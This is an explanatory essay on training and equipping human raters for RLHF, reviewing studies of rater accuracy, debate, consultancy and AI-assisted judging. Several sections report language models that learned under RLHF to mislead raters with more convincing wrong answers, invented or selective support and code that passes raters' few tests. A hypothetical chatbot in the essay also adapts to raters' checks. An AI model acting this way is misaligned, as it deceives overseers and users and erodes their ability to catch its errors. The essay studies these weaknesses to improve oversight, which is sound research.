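The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The programming result suggests that correct and incorrect programs became harder to tell apart. Greater readiness to accept programs would not explain it. About 35% of the original model's programs were correct. If that share stayed the same after training, the published figures imply that raters' sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, while their response bias (c) stayed close to zero. These are rough estimates.

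Laziness did not cause the increase in errors either. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programming raters and about three-quarters of the readers made more errors after RLHF than before.

Wen and colleagues report that the wrong answers became more coherent and seemed better supported, though the support was sometimes invented or selective. Wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that raters wrote. Running a program checks its behavior rather than its style, but even this check became less useful once the reward matched how raters tested.

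### Confidence and a more accurate reward

Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. On reading questions, they more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence. On programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students rating them knew the problems were hard.

The pay scheme makes the programming figures hard to interpret. A student who had no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, $3 by guessing with 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they advise against treating the percentages as real probabilities.

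The most informative comparison for rater training is with models that the researchers rewarded for being correct. Raters judged these models on 160 of the questions. The models answered correctly more often, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the imperfect reward. On programs, raters' confidence also matched their accuracy better.

Yet approval of these better models rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward had depended only on which answer the model chose, so its arguments remained unconvincing and many raters chose "unsure". A developer comparing the models by approval alone would have preferred those that had become more convincing over those that had become more accurate.

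### Doubts about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to settle the answer in about 87% of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

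The critics repeated the training for one of the three setups, the reading task with a reward based on general preferences. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original experiment. They then used a newer model, showed the whole passage to both models and asked for reasoning before the answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original drop in accuracy.

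The programming task had milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. The critics did not rerun this task.

Wen and colleagues told critics that the flawed rewards were part of the design, because real raters also have limited time and information. That is true of many raters, such as those with five minutes to check a medical answer. The argument is less persuasive as a defence of hiding the passage from the model itself, and the paper had presented its method as standard RLHF.

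Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their criticism does not undermine its measurements, which show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these models after RLHF. It is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

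### Assertive wording and missed errors

An earlier experiment shows one way raters' weaknesses could enter a reward. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models to summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious, assertive, simple or complex. Raters from Prolific checked 1,500 answers for several kinds of error, with written instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

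| Style requested | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex and technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters were most likely to miss errors in assertive answers. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught about 9% of the faulty assertive answers, compared with 21% of those with no requested style and 57% of the cautious ones. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only about 50 to 60 answers per style. They also combine the verdicts of several raters, so some raters may have spotted errors but been outvoted.

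Technical vocabulary made little difference to how many errors raters reported, so a briefing that told them to distrust jargon would have missed the main problem here, as it might with irrelevant neuroscience. Telling raters to look facts up did not prevent the problem either, but we can't know whether it helped because there was no comparison group without this instruction.

Other raters scored the same answers for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). A reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour assertiveness. The researchers saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than other models of similar quality and was the only one they describe as trained with full RLHF. But the models differed in too many ways to attribute this to RLHF with any confidence.

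Hosking and colleagues suggest that a pool of trained, well-motivated raters might partly solve these problems, but they did not test this. Wen and colleagues screened their raters and gave them practice and financial incentives, yet the raters still judged the model's outputs less accurately after RLHF.

### Later studies of stronger models

Later work has found similar patterns without repeating the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluency and citations strongly influence people's evaluations and can hide factual errors.

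The largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 Prolific raters. The tasks, which included checking facts, detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, were chosen because they were still difficult for current models. Groups of three raters working without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The raters were right on 12.7% of all items where Sonnet was wrong, so they had something to contribute.

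That contribution shrank when raters saw AI suggestions. When Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the questions it got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the loss. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. The models had not been trained on these raters' judgements, so although the study shows that people can come to share a strong model's mistakes, it does not show that a model adapted to the raters.

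Relying on generic checks also seems to remain a weakness in programming. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran routine checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters improved with experience until an AI assistant no longer helped them. The paper argues that rater quality will have to keep rising as AI improves, and suggests building assistants that teach raters.

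### Why a fixed test can overstate the value of training

Most studies of rater training use a fixed set of items. The Estonian students all judged the same eight solutions, and Clark and colleagues' raters judged texts from a version of GPT-3 that did not change. *EduPanel* (2026) also used a fixed set, though it did not study training. Experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, caught 44% of the planted errors, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. A fixed test like this is sound for measuring a skill at one moment, but it cannot measure how the system's errors would change if the experts' verdicts became a reward for training it.

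Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions and gets 100 wrong. Half of the wrong answers cite sources that don't exist, and the other half misreport real ones. Untrained raters accept 60% of each kind. After a tutorial teaches raters to look up every source, they accept only 20% of the answers with invented sources, but still accept 60% of those that misreport real ones. The developer uses their ratings to train a new chatbot, which rarely invents sources. The last two rows show two possible outcomes.

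| Chatbot and raters | Invented sources | Misreported sources | Wrong answers accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot, untrained raters | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60% |
| Old chatbot, trained raters | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
| New chatbot misreports sources instead | 10 | 90 | 56 | 56% |
| New chatbot gives right answers instead | 10 | 50 | 32 | 53% |

A fixed test covers only the first two rows and shows a large benefit. If the new chatbot misreports sources instead of inventing them, most of that benefit disappears, even though the raters still remember everything they learned. Similarly, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards AI-written research for appearing correct to its judges, so the remaining errors may become steadily harder for them to spot.

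If the new chatbot gives right answers instead, the false acceptance rate still rises from 40% to 53%, because the remaining errors are the harder ones. But raters now accept only 32 wrong answers instead of 40. So a higher false acceptance rate after RLHF doesn't by itself show that the tutorial backfired. A developer also has to know how many answers are wrong, which is why it mattered that correctness barely changed in Wen and colleagues' main experiment.

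Developers can slow the decline by replacing practice items with wrong answers that trained raters recently accepted, though experts would have to find those answers each time. Teaching a procedure, such as comparing the claim with the cited page, should stay useful longer than teaching a list of typical faults. But the programming raters had a procedure too, and it failed because their tests were few and predictable.

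### Better raters, better reward

The case for training raters is that they help to create the reward as well as judge its results. If they penalise more errors, the reward favours correct answers more strongly. The models rewarded for real correctness improved and misled raters less, which supports this case. But that reward was perfect, and no tutorial will produce perfect raters. The experiment compared a reward based on two tests per program with one based on all the tests, and the effect of using five or ten is unknown.

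Whether training for approval makes a chatbot more accurate probably depends largely on whether it can find the right answer. In the critics' rerun, a model that could read the whole passage became more accurate, but one that saw only the opening did not. Better raters should likewise help most when the chatbot knows enough to satisfy them honestly.

The computer-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to testing the whole chain from raters to reward. The researchers tried training raters, and also tried showing them each route's score under the chosen rule. When raters saw the scores, reward models learned from their ratings generally led to near-perfect play more often. Training alone improved the result for only one of the two rules. The game contained no persuasive wrong answers, so a program in training could not exploit what raters failed to notice.

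To find out which effect is larger, a developer could randomly assign non-experts to take a tutorial or not, and build a separate reward model from each group's ratings. The developer would use each reward model to train several copies of the same chatbot, since a single copy might differ by chance. New raters, some with the tutorial and some without, would judge answers from all the chatbots. Experts would mark the same answers, and their marks would not be used in training.

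If the tutorial group's chatbots gave more right answers, and users received fewer wrong answers that raters had accepted, the better reward would have outweighed the model's adaptation to the raters. If correctness stayed the same and the tutorial no longer improved raters' d′ on the new answers, adaptation would have cancelled the benefit. Repeating the cycle several times would show whether an early gain lasts. Adding a group whose tutorial gets new practice items after each round would show whether those items preserve the gain.

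Such a trial would take a lot of rater time but could be done. The reading reward based on verdicts used 8,525 verdicts. At three minutes each, collecting that many would take about 430 hours per group in every round, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study. A smaller first step would be to keep their programming task and vary only the number of tests in the reward, from two up to the full set, to see how much better the reward has to be before training the model stops making raters less accurate.

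## Judges given debates, arguments or research tools

Besides training raters, a developer can change what they see, for instance by adding the case against an answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) considered both approaches for debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the first AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the second recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who wouldn't have thought of the passport problem can still follow the argument.

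In debate, the developer trains two AI systems to win, hoping that honesty is the winning strategy. Whether honesty wins depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected, only as an intuition, that debate would correct the errors of judges above some level of ability and amplify the errors of judges below it. If so, a little training could make a large difference for judges near that level.

They hoped researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", and suggested trying practice, peer review and lessons in mapping arguments. They also advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't, so that the experimenters can tell whether a judge was right.

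### What forecasters learned in under an hour

The model for superjudges came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a no-fly zone over Syria by a certain date, and the project randomly assigned some volunteers to training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four.

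The training took about 45 minutes at first and was designed never to exceed an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and other common biases. They answered questions along the way to check their understanding.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

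Trained forecasters scored 10 to 12% better than untrained ones in the first two years and 6 to 7% better in the last two. In the first year, the average score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with it (lower is better). On a question with two outcomes, that is roughly the difference between giving the eventual outcome a 54% chance and a 56% chance. The effect was small but consistent, and the training cost very little.

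Mellers and colleagues found that training improved forecasters' calibration, so events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. It also improved their resolution, which is high when forecasters give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Resolution is the nearest equivalent here to d′. Forecasters can't improve it by becoming more doubtful about everything, so the training did more than make them more cautious.

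Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each tournament, which lasted about nine months. These results don't show how long the effect of a single session lasts, because forecasters took the first year's training at the start of the tournament and could reread it throughout, and the project revised the material in later years. Irving and Askell's claim that the training still helped one to two years later is stronger than the published results support.

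The volunteers also differed from most paid raters. In the first two years, everyone needed a bachelor's degree to enter, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. They chose which questions to answer, and Chang and colleagues analysed only volunteers who had answered more than 30 questions in a year.

Training was not the strongest influence on accuracy. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for forecasts made at different points in a question's life:

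| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, and the project then put them in teams together. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average, as they should have if luck had explained their early success. Because the project selected and teamed them at the same time, we can't tell from the figures how much of their success came from talent and how much from working with other strong forecasters. Still, a developer who wants exceptionally good judges may gain more by looking for them than by training everyone.

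### Why rating teaches less than forecasting

Forecasters eventually find out what happened, so every question becomes a gold item without an expert having to mark it. The project also showed forecasters their own scores. A rater who accepts a wrong answer about tenancy law, by contrast, usually never learns that it was wrong.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards people for admitting doubt. A forecaster who has no idea which of two outcomes is right scores 0.5 by saying 50%, but averages 1 by guessing with full confidence. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, a rater with no idea earned the most by guessing with full confidence.

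Feedback can't explain the benefit of the training, though, because untrained forecasters saw their scores too. People who had spent a year in the tournament also did not forecast significantly better than newcomers. The feedback may have come too slowly, since questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. A tutorial with gold items can give the answer within seconds, as Milička and colleagues did in their experiment on recognising AI text, but only for items that somebody has already marked.

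One of the lessons could carry over to rating. In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts. The most accurate forecasts drew on "comparison classes", or how often similar events had turned out a certain way, though this may be because better forecasters used the method more. A rater could start from how often a chatbot is right about children's doses, but this has the same limit as Goldman's track records.

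Forecasters also had no opponent adapting to their weaknesses, whereas an AI system trained to win debates might adapt to its judges' weaknesses.

### Hearing both sides

Irving and Askell's informal trials showed how much the format can matter. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson acting as judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout, which required no training.

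Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or human adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

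In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people through Prolific, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim true or false, read three rounds of argument from either one copy of GPT-4o or two copies arguing opposite sides, and then judged the claim again. Judges could question the AI systems, which had sources to cite.

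| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's advantage of ten percentage points was statistically significant overall. It came mainly from judges with mainstream views, whom a single adviser often talked out of correct answers. These judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of these single-adviser (consultancy) sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Debate's advantage was smaller among sceptical judges, and it is uncertain because Rahman and colleagues report conflicting p-values for it, 0.2 in the text and below 0.01 in a caption.

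People can defer to a single adviser. The published figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.66. A judge with the same d′ but no bias towards acceptance would have been right about 63% of the time. Believing the adviser too readily therefore explains only part of the gap, and the opposing arguments seem to have also supplied useful information.

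Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and "mirror" molecules, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate about them and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

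The debate group's gain doesn't seem to have come even partly from people abandoning bad guesses and picking at random, which could have raised the group's score because it started below chance. About 35% of those who were initially wrong switched to the right statement, while about 11% of those who were initially right switched to the wrong one. Random switching would have produced similar rates. Still, 57.6% is a modest score for a question with two options, and for a group this size it isn't clearly better than guessing. No subject experts had verified the statements.

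People's average confidence rose more with the single adviser, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after debate, where it rose from 58 to 68. Accuracy fell slightly with the single adviser.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one claim helped people judge another claim on the same subject. After reading about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on a different claim afterwards. The p-value was 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so this does not establish that the debate helped people judge the other claim. The researchers point out that people scored almost the same whether or not the final question was the one debated. But the results are compatible with accuracy on a different claim being anywhere from 13 points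 lower to 15 points higher than on the debated one, so they do not rule out a large loss.

Even a clear result would have shown that judges carried over knowledge rather than skill. Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers can use that fact to answer another question about those airliners. The fact won't help them judge a debate on tenancy law, though a better way of weighing arguments might.

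Combining judges' verdicts worked better than having judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual verdicts into threes and took the majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people who had read a debate then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Calibration sessions that rely on discussion alone may also do little to improve accuracy.

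### An adviser who is usually right

In consultancy, a judge who always follows the adviser scores 50%, so judges have good reason to resist. Raters usually face a chatbot that is right much more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this harder case in *Confirmation bias*, using two experiments with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

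In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-option questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Everyone received instructions, which took a median of 18 minutes. The instructions suggested asking the chatbot for specific facts before asking for the answer, presenting each option separately as true or false, and asking for detailed reasoning.

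Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the chatbot gave when asked directly. The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall. They made people more accurate on questions where the chatbot was wrong, without a comparable drop where it was right. This result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it is the kind of improvement developers want from raters who are looking for errors.

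People followed advice at almost the same rates as in the COVID-19 experiment, although the chatbot was right more often here. The second row combines people who saw the arguments with people who didn't, and its figures are approximate.

| Source of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser on COVID-19, right about half the time | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
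| Chatbot on law, medicine and Lojban, right 75% of the time | 82% | 63% | 0.60 | −0.62 |

In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the chatbot had given a wrong one when the researchers asked it the question beforehand. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Questioning a chatbot can therefore expose its errors, and people can presumably learn to do this. But since all participants had the same instructions, the experiment can't show whether the instructions helped. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that looking for contradictions will work on a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

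Their analysis of an earlier experiment suggests another reason for caution. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. But in the data on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy raises scores without skill in judging answers, and it no longer improves on the chatbot's score when the chatbot knows everything the rater knows.

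### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

People in the first experiment could not check the chatbot's claims elsewhere. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had reliably done a smaller version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

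The lists of suggested points did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, and there was no significant difference on questions where GPT-4 was wrong. Specialists thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Such a list is close to a briefing written for one item, so this result shows how much such a briefing depends on who chooses the points.

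Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research still had some value.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, but a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Someone checking the wrong answer about ibuprofen might confirm that the two drugs leave the body by separate routes and feel reassured, although the drugs could still interact. Looking for an interaction warning would be a better test, because finding one would show that the answer is wrong. Training could teach raters to choose checks that can expose a wrong answer. The experiment did not test such training, but it does show that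 giving people permission to search and 20 minutes to do it is not enough.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for the people who saw GPT-4's answer alone. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who always followed GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so seeing its answers probably brought the scores of strong and weak researchers closer together. If superjudges exist, showing them the AI's answer first may make them harder to identify. Ten people are too few to estimate how common superjudges are.

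Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which debate or a similar method had helped human judges more than hearing a strong model argue for its own answer. The debate experiments did find gains over consultancy, but the adviser in consultancy is wrong half the time.

### Help with the task and training for it

Most of these experiments varied what judges saw and gave everyone the same preparation, so they are evidence about tools and formats.

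| Experiment | Judges' preparation | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | A lesson of up to an hour, for some | The lesson |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Instructions, for everyone | Arguments for both answers |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | A miniature version of the task, for everyone | AI-written points to research |
| Rahman and colleagues | Screening by belief, then several claims each | Debate or a single adviser |
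| Carro and colleagues | No practice items, and one debate each | Debate, a single adviser or discussion |

Only the forecasting project tested training, and that training covered probability rather than technical answers. The other experiments don't show whether practice with feedback would make someone a better judge of debates.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared two kinds of help on the 122 questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. In one condition, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Judging from the published p-values, the difference between those gains could be due to chance. But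 raters also seemed to defer to the model, since they tended to settle on its first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

This does not necessarily conflict with the benefit of two-sided arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, because one of the two arguments there always supported the right answer. GPT-5-mini's two suggestions could both be wrong, in which case neither explanation would support the right answer.

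In the other condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those it was unsure of to a rater, and combined all the answers. This method did not show the same imbalance between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. It helped with looking up facts and with questions about long texts, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions from GPQA fell by 41.7 points. It also did not improve the detection of deception. When asked to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening. Xu and colleagues tested only a few questions of each kind, so the individual figures are rough. Still, the gardening case shows that when an AI system chooses the checks, raters can answer every smaller question correctly without addressing the original one.

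Some developers already give raters AI tools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators could use search engines, chatbots and specialised models to decide which of two answers was better. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI system run any code, but they could not leave the decision to the AI. Each pair came with its own AI-drafted guideline explaining what to look for. NVIDIA's project, by contrast, banned AI tools.

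Liu and colleagues report that both human annotation and the rules for it contributed to the quality of their reward models, which outperformed other public ones on seven benchmarks. The results are encouraging for the whole procedure, which also used AI systems to label and filter millions of pairs, but they don't show that individual raters judged more accurately or that they learned anything they could use without the tools.

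High accuracy with a tool is poor evidence that the tool has trained anyone. In the street-labelling experiment by Li and colleagues, people who received prompts made far fewer mistakes than people without prompts, but their quiz scores improved no more. Practising with help may even weaken unaided skill. In a four-week study at MIT, people's unaided judgement got worse after they practised with AI assistance.

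A rater who always has the tool may need unaided skill mainly when the tool makes the same mistake as the chatbot under review, because only the rater could then notice it. A developer can measure any loss of this skill by switching off the tool on some gold items and comparing the raters' d′ with what it was before they started using the tool. A second group that practises for just as long without the tool would show whether the tool caused any decline.
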